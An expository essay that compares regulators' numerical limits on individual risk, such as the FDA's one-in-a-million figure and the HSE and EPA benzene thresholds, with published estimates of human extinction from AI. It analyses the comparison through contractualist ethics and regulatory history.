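# Regulatory limits on individual risk compared with estimates of human extinction from AI

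## The comparison and the ideas it uses

Regulators in many countries set numerical limits on the risk of death or serious illness that a product, a factory or a power station may impose on one person. The best-known limit is one in a million over a lifetime. American food regulators adopted it in the 1970s for traces of cancer-causing drugs in meat, and other agencies later used it for other purposes. AI researchers and the heads of AI companies estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will kill everyone, and most of their estimates are a few per cent or higher.

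These estimates of extinction risk are far above regulatory limits on individual risk. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, one question asked for the probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Five per cent is 50,000 times one in a million. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Hardly anyone would accept such odds from an aircraft, a medicine or a power station, as Axios remarked in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

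In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, then an acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which fits an AI risk of about one in 1,000 a year. Dividing a flat 10% risk by one in 100 million, without accounting for the number of years it covers, gives ten million instead.

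The gap is enormous however it is calculated, but its size depends on choices that the comparison leaves out. One in a million is usually the level below which an agency does not act, and agencies often permit risks well above it. Some agencies state their limits per lifetime and others per year. Many apply them to the person with the highest exposure and estimate that person's risk using cautious assumptions, so the true risk is probably lower. The AI estimates are personal judgements about an event with no precedent. Axios noted that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

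### Two regulatory lines

The lower of the two lines that regulators draw is the *de minimis* level, below which they treat a risk as too small to be worth acting on. The phrase comes from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter that draws on a 1984 paper by C. Whipple, compares it to a policeman who doesn't stop a driver for going one mile an hour over the speed limit. According to the chapter, agencies came to want such a level because chemists had learned to detect contaminants at parts per billion or even per trillion, and carcinogens were turning out to be commonplace, some of them natural ingredients of food. Agencies had a duty to regulate all of them but only enough staff to regulate a few, so they needed a way to set the smallest risks aside.

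The upper line is the upper limit of tolerability, the risk above which a regulator normally acts or refuses permission, whatever the cost. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, drew both lines in its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which shows risk as a triangle with three bands. In the top band a risk is unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", and HSE would rule out the activity unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the middle band people tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits, such as jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, provided that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the bottom band HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually require further reductions, though operators must still take any reasonable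 precaution available.

Somebody therefore has to justify a risk above the lower line, and a risk above the upper line is normally unacceptable. The lines can be far apart. HSE's guideline for the lower one is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, and its upper limit for members of the public is one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times higher.

American agencies rarely stated upper and lower risk limits explicitly, but Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, found both in the agencies' decisions. They compared 132 federal decisions on cancer-causing substances with the risk estimates officials had at the time. The agencies always acted when the lifetime risk was above the upper limit, regardless of cost, and almost never acted when it was below the lower one. Between the limits, they regulated a substance only if doing so cost less than about $2 million per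 life saved.

Both American thresholds were lower for hazards that reached more people. For hazards that reached few people, the upper threshold was about four in 1,000 and the lower was one in 10,000. For hazards that reached the whole country, they were roughly three in 10,000 and one in a million. An agency could thus ignore a lifetime risk of one in 100,000, ten times the well-known one-in-a-million figure, if only a small group bore it. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) warn in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* that American officials may call a risk "acceptable" or "insignificant" without meaning that it is de minimis. Agencies have discretion over risks between the two thresholds, and their decisions depend on the quality of the evidence, the number of people exposed and the cost of control.

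### Whose risk, and over how long

Individual risk is the probability that a hazard kills a specified person, or makes them ill, over a stated period. Maximum individual risk is the estimate for the most exposed person, such as someone who lives at a factory's fence for a lifetime. Population risk is the expected number of deaths or illnesses among everyone exposed.

The same risk of one in a million can mean quite different things under these headings. Sadowitz and Graham point out that the Food and Drug Administration used it to protect some 200 million American meat-eaters. If all of them bore the full risk, the population risk would be 200 cancers over a lifetime, or about three a year. Several offices of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied the figure to a hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure. If 10,000 people live near a plant and the most exposed of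 them bears a risk of one in a million, the expected number of cancers among all 10,000 is at most 0.01.

Agencies have sometimes based their decisions on the number of cancers expected across the whole population. Travis and colleagues quote a decision in which the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants because so few cancers would result overall, even though it conceded that the risk to the nearest residents was relatively high. They also stress that the risk estimates are upper bounds. The official estimate for the sweetener saccharin was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, and the Food and Drug Administration said the true number lay between zero and 1,200.

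Time needs a formula. Suppose that a person faces the same probability *p* of death from a hazard every year. The chance of surviving it for one year is 1 − *p*, and for *T* years (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance that it kills the person at some point in those years is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

When *p* is tiny, this is almost exactly *p* times *T*, so one can convert ordinary regulatory risks between annual and lifetime figures by multiplying or dividing by the number of years. The American figure of one in a million over a 70-year life is about 1.4 in 100 million a year. HSE's figure of one in a million *per year* is about seven in 100,000 over 70 years, which is 70 times looser than the American figure.

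The shortcut is inaccurate for large risks. Multiplying a 10% annual risk by 70 years gives 700%, whereas the formula gives 99.9%. A 10% risk within one decade, if spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year, which is roughly 730,000 times 1.4 in 100 million a year. If the figures are not converted to annual risks, 10% is 100,000 times one in a million. Both ratios are correct, but the first compares the risk in each year of the decade, while the second compares a decade of one hazard with a lifetime of the other. Anyone who quotes a ratio should say which comparison it uses.

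### Contractualism and the individual's complaint

This arithmetic has moral force only if some reason behind the limits also applies to AI. One candidate comes from contractualism, the theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject, on his or her own behalf, a principle that permits it. The individual's objection is called a complaint. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes two restrictions on complaints. The first is that a person may object only to what a principle does to that person, and cannot appeal to total human welfare. The second is that complaints are compared one against one, without adding them up.

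Contractualism conflicts with utilitarianism because it bans aggregation, or adding up burdens across people. In Scanlon's example, Jones is receiving agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes while millions are watching. He should be rescued however many viewers there are, because none of them would lose anything comparable to what he is suffering. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) explains that someone also cannot reasonably reject a principle merely because it burdens them if every alternative would place a much greater burden on somebody else.

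The Jones case is easy because everyone knows who is in pain. Regulators almost never know who the victim will be, and contractualists disagree about such cases. Curran gives an example. A disease threatens a million people and will kill exactly one of them, but nobody can find out which one. A pill removes the danger but makes everyone who takes it feel sick. Should a health authority hand it out?

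Suppose full health is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the nausea reduces each person's well-being by 0.001. Before anyone knows the outcome, each person's expected loss from going without the pill is 10 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.00001, which is a hundredth of the loss from nausea. Under ex ante contractualism, the strength of a complaint depends on this expected loss, so everyone has a stronger complaint against the pill than against the disease, and the authority should not distribute it. Under ex post contractualism, the strength of a complaint depends on the actual outcome. Someone will lose 10 without the pill, while nobody will lose more than 0.001 with it. The person who would die, whoever that is, therefore has a stronger complaint than anyone else, and the authority should distribute the pill.

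Philosophers still argue over which version is right. Scanlon began with the ex post version and later endorsed the ex ante one. The ex ante version matters for the regulatory comparison because an ex ante complaint, like individual risk, involves one person, one harm and the probability of that harm to that person.

If each of the million instead runs a separate one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there may be none or several. The chance of at least one death is 63%, and of at least two, 26%. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, gets the same percentages from a one-in-forty-million risk to each of forty million Californians, and suggests that the ex post view rank people by how badly they fare in each possible outcome. "The worst-off person", whoever that turns out to be, then has a complaint against death at 63% of full strength,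 the second worst-off has one at 26%, and so on. The ex ante complaints are the same as in the original example, because each person's risk is still one in a million.

### Why extinction is different

In another version of the example, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the disease kills all million people together, and otherwise it kills none. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before, but there is no possible outcome in which one person dies and the rest live. Curran puts AI in this class, along with asteroids and supervolcanoes, because everyone's fate depends on whether the same catastrophe happens.

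The two versions of contractualism therefore nearly agree about extinction. On the ex post view, the complaint was strong because there was certain, or at least likely, to be a victim. With extinction, the worst-off person dies only if everybody dies, so that person's complaint is only death multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe, the same as on the ex ante view. The complaint is trivial on either view if the probability is one in a million, but at 5% it is worth 0.5 on the scale above, or 500 times the nausea.

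Extinction also simplifies the regulators' definitions, because everyone alive at the time bears the whole probability. No one is more exposed than the rest, as a fence-line resident would be, so the maximum individual risk is the same as the individual risk. (Over a long period, someone aged 80 bears only the part of the risk that falls within their remaining years.) Population risk is harder to interpret. In a world of about eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths, but the actual toll would be either zero or eight billion.

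People who would never be born have no such complaint. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) reports that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick agree with Scanlon that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence, so the loss of future generations cannot be what makes extinction wrong. Finneron-Burns points instead to people who already exist and would die early. Their complaint resembles that of the people a regulator's limit might protect.

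### The argument

With these ideas in hand, the bare comparison can become an argument:

1. Regulators limit the risk of death or serious illness that an activity may impose on any one person.
2. The best explanation of this practice is a contractualist principle: each person can object to the risk that he or she bears, and small gains to many other people do not add up to an answer.
3. AI, on published estimates, imposes on every living person a risk far above those limits.
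4. So the principle behind existing practice already condemns the risk from AI.

The comparison is appealing because it seems to require so little. A government that would close a chemical plant to protect the person living nearest to it would only have to apply the same standard to AI, without valuing the distant future or accepting a new theory of catastrophe.

What follows from the first premise depends on which limit it means. If it means the de minimis level, the argument can show at most that AI developers owe everyone a justification. Only the upper limit of tolerability could support a refusal. The second premise is an inference from what regulators do to why they do it, and other explanations are possible. HSE names three kinds of criterion: equity, which starts from each individual's right to a certain level of protection; utility, which weighs costs against benefits; and technology,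 which requires the best available controls. HSE says the equity criterion governs the top band of the triangle, while utility is the main criterion below it. The third premise uses a survey answer or a researcher's hunch where a regulator would expect an engineer's or toxicologist's calculation. It also treats AI as one activity, although no single operator runs it and no single licence covers it.

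## Food additives and animal drugs: the origin of one in a million

The figure of one in a million comes from the regulation of drug residues in beef. In the 1970s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive a test for traces of a cancer-causing drug in meat must be before the agency could accept that there were none. The law did not specify a number and, on a plain reading, did not allow one.

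### The Delaney Clause and its exception

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that a food additive was safe before they sold it. James Delaney, a congressman from New York who had led an inquiry into chemicals in food, secured a clause under which no additive counts as safe if it induces cancer when people or animals eat it. Congress passed an almost identical clause for colourings in 1960. In *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, Merrill (1988), who was the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977, reads the clause as a judgement that neither the benefits of an ingredient nor the size of its risk should count.

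Congress was so strict because nobody knew how to find a safe dose. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), a memoir of his years as an FDA scientist, Rodricks recalls that the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, cited a National Cancer Institute report in his testimony. The institute's scientists could not tell "how much or how little of a carcinogen would be required" to give a person cancer.

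The ban soon conflicted with farming practice. Since about 1950 American farmers had been using diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to make livestock grow faster, and evidence was accumulating that it caused cancer in laboratory animals. In 1962 Congress added an exception, now called the DES proviso, which allows farmers to give a carcinogenic drug to food animals if it does not harm the animals and if inspectors, using a government-approved test, find "no residue" of it in the meat, milk or eggs.

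No chemist can prove that a residue is totally absent, because every test has a limit of detection, below which a residue may or may not be present. Cooper, who followed Merrill as chief counsel, wrote in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) that the proviso would have been "an exception that could never be applied" if the FDA had demanded such proof. But if the FDA accepted whatever the current test showed, the amount of carcinogen allowed in food would depend on how sensitive laboratory equipment was.

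Rodricks had already seen the problem with tying limits to detection in the case of aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts and one of the most potent carcinogens known. The FDA had set its limit at the lowest level that laboratories could reliably detect, which was 30 parts per billion at first and 20 by the early 1970s. By 1972 chemists could detect two parts per billion, and lowering the limit to match would have condemned a large part of the peanut crop. Rodricks writes that "safety was in the hands of analytical chemists", and he noticed that a strong carcinogen could end up with a looser limit than a weak one merely because it was harder to detect.

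The question became urgent in 1970, when researchers identified DES as the probable cause of a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The FDA acted against the drug's medical use and then had to decide what to do about DES in meat.

### A "virtually safe" dose

The agency turned to a method that was more than ten years old. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, had started from the fact that no experiment can demonstrate absolute safety. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk at that dose could still be as high as 4.5%, at the 99% level of confidence. Showing directly that a risk is below one in 100 million would take about 460 million mice without a tumour. Mantel and Bryan, both of the National Cancer Institute, added that an inflexible demand for absolute safety could backfire, because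 officials would end up accepting a tumour-free result in 100 animals as proof of it.

They proposed instead to choose a risk low enough to amount to "virtual safety" and calculate the corresponding dose. They chose one in 100 million and acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary. When later asked where it came from, Mantel answered, "We just pulled it out of a hat," according to Kelly (1991) in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*.

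For the experiment with 100 tumour-free mice, the calculation has three steps.

1. Find the highest risk that fits the result. If each mouse has a risk *P* of developing a tumour, the chance of seeing none in 100 mice is (1 − *P*)^100. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives *P* = 4.5%.
2. Place both risks on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from its centre. The lowest 4.5% of the curve lies below −1.695, and the lowest one in 100 million lies below −5.612. The distance between the two points is 3.917.
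3. Assume that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk down the curve by one standard deviation. The dose must then fall by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

The virtually safe dose is therefore 1/8,300 of the dose that the mice received. It would be 1/190,000 of that dose with ten mice and 1/1,000 with 1,000 mice, so a manufacturer who wants a higher limit has a reason to test more mice.

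The safe dose depends almost entirely on the third step, which nobody can check because the risks are too small to show up in any feasible experiment. Mantel and Bryan chose a slope of one because a shallower slope gives a lower safe dose, and measured slopes were usually steeper than one, about three for antibiotics and from ten to 50 or more for poisons. With a slope of two, the same mice would have yielded a safe dose of 1/91 of the tested dose instead of 1/8,300.

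The small numbers on the regulators' side of the comparison are upper-bound estimates, not observations. Mantel and Bryan chose each assumption so that an error would probably overstate the risk.

### From one in 100 million to one in a million

In July 1973 the FDA proposed to use this method to decide how sensitive a test for residues had to be. It would calculate the dose that carried a risk of one in 100 million, convert that dose into a concentration in meat, and require a test that could detect that concentration. If the test found nothing, the agency would accept that there was no residue. The agency described the resulting level as "arbitrary but conservative" in the Federal Register (1973), the government's official journal.

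The proposal was less cautious than Mantel and Bryan's method because the FDA planned to estimate the slope from each drug's own animal experiments, with an allowance for statistical error. Mantel and Bryan had warned that such an allowance would not make the extrapolation conservative. The FDA was otherwise careful about individuals. It would base limits on the diets of the people who eat the most of a food, and adjust them for foods, such as turkey kidneys, that people eat only occasionally. It defined the target throughout as the risk to one consumer, which matters for the later question of whether contractualism explains such limits.

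When the FDA issued its final rule in February 1977, the target had become one in a million. Rodricks credits Peter Barton Hutt, the chief counsel before Merrill, who settled on the figure after long discussions with the agency's scientists. Rodricks calls it a policy choice, not a scientific one.

The agency's own reasons appear in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, an unsigned set of notes with extracts from the Federal Register. In 1977 the FDA argued that a risk of one in a million was "of insignificant public health concern". For comparison, it gave the average American's risk of dying in a motor accident as about one in 4,000 a year. The FDA's one in a million is a lifetime risk, so the comparable motoring risk, over 70 years, is about one in 58. That is some 17,000 times the FDA's figure, rather than the 250 times found by comparing the two published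 numbers directly.

The FDA defended one in a million more fully in March 1979, when it proposed the rule again. Many people had objected to one in 100 million as needlessly strict, and the agency's head had agreed that it was "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". Outsiders had suggested figures from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA said that the permitted risk should "not significantly increase the human cancer risk" and, within that constraint, should be "as high as possible", since Congress had meant farmers and food manufacturers to have some of these products. The agency admitted that it was still "difficult to choose" between one in a million and one in 10,000, and said that it chose the stricter figure to err on the side of public health.

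Kelly's account is slightly different. She reports that the rules drew only two comments, although the FDA had expressly asked for views on one in a million as a threshold. She may be counting a different round of consultation. The FDA's notice is better evidence of the objections to the original figure.

The FDA abandoned one in 100 million because that limit would have kept useful products off farms while preventing hardly any cancers. Concern for the consumer's risk alone would have given it no reason to change. It chose one in a million as the highest risk it felt sure was negligible, not as the point at which a risk to one person starts to be objectionable. Its second choice was a hundred times looser. People who treat the figure in arguments about AI as a discovery about how much risk a person can be made to bear give it an authority that the people who chose it did not claim.

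Kelly stresses that the FDA called a risk of one in a million "essentially zero" and warned against reading it as the amount of residue that was acceptable in meat. Cooper said that below that level "the agency would not care". The FDA did not mean it as a general definition of acceptable risk either, but other agencies later borrowed the number for air pollution and hazardous waste, often without its history. In 1991 Kelly's team telephoned officials and experts at the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency, Greenpeace and many other places to ask where one in a million had come from. Someone at a federal agency replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." One person thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, but nobody could cite a source.

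The standard also depends on the model that turns a risk into a dose, which can matter more than the number. Rodricks remembers Hutt's one in a million being used with a straight-line model, in which halving the dose halves the risk, because several publications had shown that the Mantel-Bryan method could understate risks at low doses. But the 1977 text still refers to "the Mantel-Bryan calculation", so the model probably changed later.

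For the 100 mice, relaxing the target from one in 100 million to one in a million under Mantel and Bryan's method raises the safe dose only about sevenfold, from 1/8,300 of the tested dose to roughly 1/1,100. A straight line drawn down from 4.5% to one in a million gives a safe dose of 1/45,000 of the tested dose. In this example, then, one in a million with the straight-line model is stricter than one in 100 million was with Mantel and Bryan's.

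### The rule since 1987

The FDA proposed the 1977 rule again in 1979 and published another version in 1985. Cooper explains that the scheme required so much data on each drug, and on every substance the animal's body might convert it into, that it looked "wildly impractical" for most products.

The FDA withdrew its approval of DES for livestock in 1979 after a long hearing. The agency found that low levels of DES would appear in the edible tissues of cattle even when farmers had implanted the drug as the rules allowed (Federal Register, 1979). Rodricks adds that the residues did not meet the new risk-based criteria either.

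The final version came on 31 December 1987. Under it, the FDA calculates the concentration of a drug in the whole diet that would give the test animals a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million. It then assumes that the same concentration poses no significant risk to people. The 1987 rule defined anything below that concentration as "no residue", even if a laboratory could detect and measure it. *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) quotes the FDA's explanation that it had been "unable to conclude that no trace of any given substance will remain".

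Lawyers at the Department of Justice rejected this in 1995. They advised that "no residue" had to have its ordinary meaning, which rules out any residue that an approved test detects, however insignificant. The FDA deleted the definition in 2002 but kept the number as a benchmark for the test. This was still the position in August 2026, according to *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* in the eCFR, the government's regularly updated online copy of the rules. The manufacturer must supply a test sensitive enough to detect the one-in-a-million concentration, and the test must then find nothing. The manufacturer therefore has little reason to offer a more sensitive test than the rule requires, because any trace it confirms will count as a residue.

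### Dyes and the refusal of a threshold

The proviso covers only substances that farmers give to animals. The Delaney Clause had no such exception for ordinary additives and colourings, and the FDA tried to create one during the 1980s.

According to Cooper, a federal court told the FDA in 1979 that it could disregard chemicals migrating from a plastic soda bottle into the drink if the amount was too small to matter. A year later the FDA approved lead acetate, an animal carcinogen, in the hair dye Grecian Formula. Each application sent half a microgram of lead through the scalp, compared with the 35 micrograms or more already in a normal person's blood, and the FDA put the lifetime cancer risk well below one in a million. The agency thus applied the figure from the animal-drug rules to a substance that people deliberately use on themselves.

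The test case concerned two dyes used in cosmetics and externally applied drugs, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. Both had caused tumours in laboratory animals. The FDA estimated the highest lifetime risk to a user at one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. It approved both in August 1986. If all 240 million Americans then living had faced those highest risks, the orange dye would have caused about 0.01 cancers over their lifetimes and the red dye about 27.

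Merrill recounts that the FDA defended the approvals by claiming an inherent power to overlook trivial matters, without trying to reconcile them with the wording of the statute. It relied on an earlier ruling that agencies usually have such a power "unless Congress has been extraordinarily rigid". The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the approvals, and on 23 October 1987 a federal appeals court overturned them in *Public Citizen v. Young*. The judges held that Congress had been that rigid about colourings, so once the FDA finds that a dye induces cancer in animals, it must refuse approval, however small the risk to people. They left open whether the clause on food additives worked differently.

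What officials told Congress in 1960 supports the court's reading. According to Merrill, Flemming assured a House committee that the FDA had no scientific basis for seeking authority to approve any carcinogenic colour, and promised that the agency would return to Congress if one ever emerged. By 1986 the FDA thought it had that basis, but it had not returned to Congress.

Ten weeks after the judgment, the FDA published its final rule on animal drugs. American law now barred a skin dye with an estimated risk of one in 19 billion, while the FDA could treat a drug residue in beef as no residue even if its risk was 19,000 times as high. This difference came from a proviso that Congress had limited to substances given to food animals, and no theory about consumers' interests would produce it.

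Congress didn't insist on zero risk either when a product was popular enough. The FDA concluded that saccharin broke three safety standards and moved to ban it in 1977, but Congress passed a law to keep it on sale. The official upper-bound estimate was 1,200 extra cases of cancer a year. In a population of 220 million, that is a lifetime risk of about four in 10,000 for the average American, or 400 times the FDA's threshold. Hutt, by then in private practice, welcomed the change in attitude. In *Unresolved Issues in the Conflict Between Individual Freedom and Government Control* (1978), he listed foods containing substances that had caused cancer in test animals, including charcoal-broiled steak, egg yolk, peanuts and coffee, and argued that a food supply without risk was unattainable.

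Anyone who compares AI risk with "the risk that regulators allow in food" needs to specify which of these decisions they mean. Where the Delaney Clause applies in full, there is no numerical limit to compare with an estimate for AI, because the clause prohibits substances that cause cancer regardless of how often they do so.

In January 2025 the FDA applied the clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, after health and consumer groups petitioned it to do so. High doses had caused tumours in male rats. The FDA said that the tumours arose through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the evidence did not show a danger to people who eat the dye. The statute still required it to revoke the approval, and it gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to remove the dye.

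## Benzene in American workplaces and air

Benzene is a liquid that evaporates quickly, and people who breathe enough of the vapour can develop leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits Americans' exposure to it at work, and the EPA limits exposure for those who live near the plants that release it. During the 1980s judges rejected the way each agency had been dealing with carcinogens, and both agencies had to decide how large a cancer risk must be before it matters. OSHA settled on one in 1,000 over a working life, while the EPA chose one in 10,000 over a lifetime for the most exposed neighbour and one in a million for as many people as possible. These figures differ by a factor of up to 1,000, depending on who breathes the benzene and which statute protects them.

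### A significant risk at work

In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing voluntary limit of ten parts per million for benzene in workplace air. In 1977 government researchers reported at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. In February 1978 it cut the benzene limit to one part per million.

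OSHA had asked only whether one part per million was the lowest feasible limit for benzene, not whether ten parts per million was dangerous. An industry witness testified that, even on the most cautious extrapolation, existing exposures would kill at most two workers in 30,000 every six years. That is a risk of at most one in 2,000 over a 45-year working life. OSHA declined to rely on the estimate, replying that nobody could measure the benefits of a lower limit precisely and that it had to choose the most protective level.

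In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the new limit was invalid. The statute allowed only standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, so OSHA must first find that workers face a "significant risk" that a new limit would reduce. Thousands of substances in American workplaces were known or suspected carcinogens, and OSHA's policy would have let it impose enormous costs on their users for little or no visible benefit.

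Stevens gave two examples to illustrate significance. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". If the odds are one in 1,000 that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant". The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them significance begins. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, although four, including Stevens, supported the requirement of a significant risk.

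The examples also use different units, since the risk from water is per drink. Someone who drinks five glasses a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about 1.3 in 10,000, which is more than the EPA would later presume acceptable for a factory's nearest neighbour.

OSHA has nevertheless since used a risk of one in 1,000 over 45 years of work as its benchmark for a significant risk. In 1987 it reissued the limit of one part per million, this time with a risk assessment. It estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about ten at the new limit. These figures are not directly comparable with the industry witness's, which were based on workers' actual exposures. An employer who complied with the new limit could still expose workers to about ten times the benchmark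 risk.

This is possible because one in 1,000 is the level of risk at which OSHA may regulate, and employers may lawfully impose a higher one. Once OSHA finds a significant risk, the statute requires it to protect workers as far as is feasible. The lowest limit an industry can meet may still leave a risk well above one in 1,000.

People who defend looser limits at work usually point out that workers are adults who are paid and can find out about the hazards, while a plant's neighbours include children and may gain nothing from it. Stevens based his opinion on the wording of one statute, not on these arguments, and the EPA was acting under a different statute.

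### The vinyl chloride judgment

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to levels that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, this seemed to require zero emissions, much as the Delaney Clause required zero carcinogens in food.

The EPA faced this problem with vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. It estimated that plants without emission controls were causing up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. A complete ban on emissions might have closed the whole industry, so in 1976 the EPA instead required the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. It proposed a stricter limit in 1977 but withdrew the proposal in 1985, partly because of the cost. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group,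 sued, arguing that the Act required zero emissions.

Bork (1987) rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington. He held that Congress had not demanded zero emissions, but that the EPA had substituted feasibility for health. At the hearing, a judge had asked the EPA's lawyer about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer answered that the agency could set the limit at 99 parts per million if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much.

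The court required the EPA to make two decisions in a fixed order.

1. Decide what level of emissions is "safe", considering only the risk to health. Safe does not mean free of risk. The EPA has to judge "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live", but it may not consider cost or feasibility.
2. Set the legal limit at that level or below it, so as to leave an ample margin for what scientists do not yet know. Here the EPA may take cost and feasibility into account.

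The EPA can therefore cite the cost of control as a reason not to reduce an acceptable risk further, but not as a reason to allow an unacceptable one. If it finds no level of emissions acceptable, it must set the limit at zero.

### Four definitions of an acceptable risk

The EPA had used similar reasoning for benzene, and after the judgment it asked the court to send its benzene decisions back for reconsideration. In EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1988), a proposal published that July, the agency put forward four ways of making the health-only decision:

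- Judge each case on all the health evidence together, with a preference for a maximum individual risk of one in 10,000 or less.
- Accept up to one case of cancer a year from each category of plant, across the whole country.
- Accept a maximum individual risk of up to one in 10,000.
- Accept a maximum individual risk of up to one in a million.

The proposal asked the public how the EPA should balance risks to individuals against risks to the population. A limit on total cases and a limit on individual risk can lead to opposite decisions. A plant that gave one neighbour a 50% lifetime chance of cancer and affected nobody else would cause only 0.007 cases a year, far below the limit of one. But a category of plants that gave 200 million people the same one-in-a-million risk as the FDA's meat-eaters would cause almost three cases a year while meeting even the strictest individual limit.

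The EPA expected both fixed limits on individual risk to close some plants permanently, because no known technology could meet them. It received more than 275 comments, most of which favoured either the case-by-case approach or the limit of one in a million.

The final rule, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), combined all four. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the agency starts with the most exposed person and generally presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 is acceptable. It then considers other health evidence, including the number of people at each level of risk, the total number of cases and the strength of the evidence that the pollutant causes cancer in humans, and can accept a higher risk or reject a lower one as a result. EPA warned that a risk might be unacceptable if enough people were exposed, even if the maximum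 individual risk was low.

The EPA uses the figure of one in a million when it decides on the margin of safety. It tries to bring as many people as possible down to that level, but it considers the cost and whether the technology exists. A neighbour whose risk is five in 100,000 is within the presumptive limit but above the level the EPA aims for, and may or may not get further protection.

The EPA defended its choice of one in 10,000 by citing its own survey of risks in American life, in which the lifetime risk of premature death ranged from one in ten to one in ten million. The EPA concluded that no single factor made a risk acceptable, but observed that one in 10,000 fell within this range and was lower than many common risks. But the range also included one in 1,000 and one in a million. The EPA's better argument was consistency with its earlier decisions, many of which had held maximum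 individual risks to about one in 10,000 or less.

The EPA complained that the court had made it judge risks on health grounds alone, without considering the benefits of an activity, the feasibility of control or other factors "that EPA (or anyone) would normally consider". Of all the American rules on benzene, this health-only decision comes closest to contractualism, since it protects the most exposed person regardless of what others would gain. But the EPA adopted it because the court required it to, and thought it an odd way to judge acceptable risk.

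### How the EPA estimates the highest risk

The limit of one in 10,000 applies to an upper-bound estimate, which the EPA builds from separate estimates of potency and exposure. Scientists have to estimate potency from heavily exposed people or animals, such as workers who breathed air containing many parts per million of benzene. A plant's neighbours usually breathe no more than a few parts per billion, so scientists extrapolate from high doses to low ones, as they do for drug residues in meat, commonly along a straight line. The line's slope, called the unit risk, is the lifetime cancer risk for each unit of the chemical's concentration in the air.

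For exposure, the EPA estimates how much a plant emits and models how the emissions spread. It takes the highest long-term concentration in the model and assumes that somebody breathes it 24 hours a day for 70 years. The calculation is then simple:

maximum individual risk = unit risk × highest concentration

To find the population risk, the EPA needs the number of people *N* at each level of lifetime risk *R*. Dividing the total by 70 gives the expected number of cases in a year:

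cases per year = (*N*₁*R*₁ + *N*₂*R*₂ + …) / 70

For example, the EPA estimated that about 100 people living near certain coke plants would have lifetime risks of between one and two in 10,000. If their average risk is 1.5 in 10,000, the formula gives 100 × 0.00015 / 70, or about 0.0002 cases a year. That is one case every 5,000 years, which matches the EPA's published figure.

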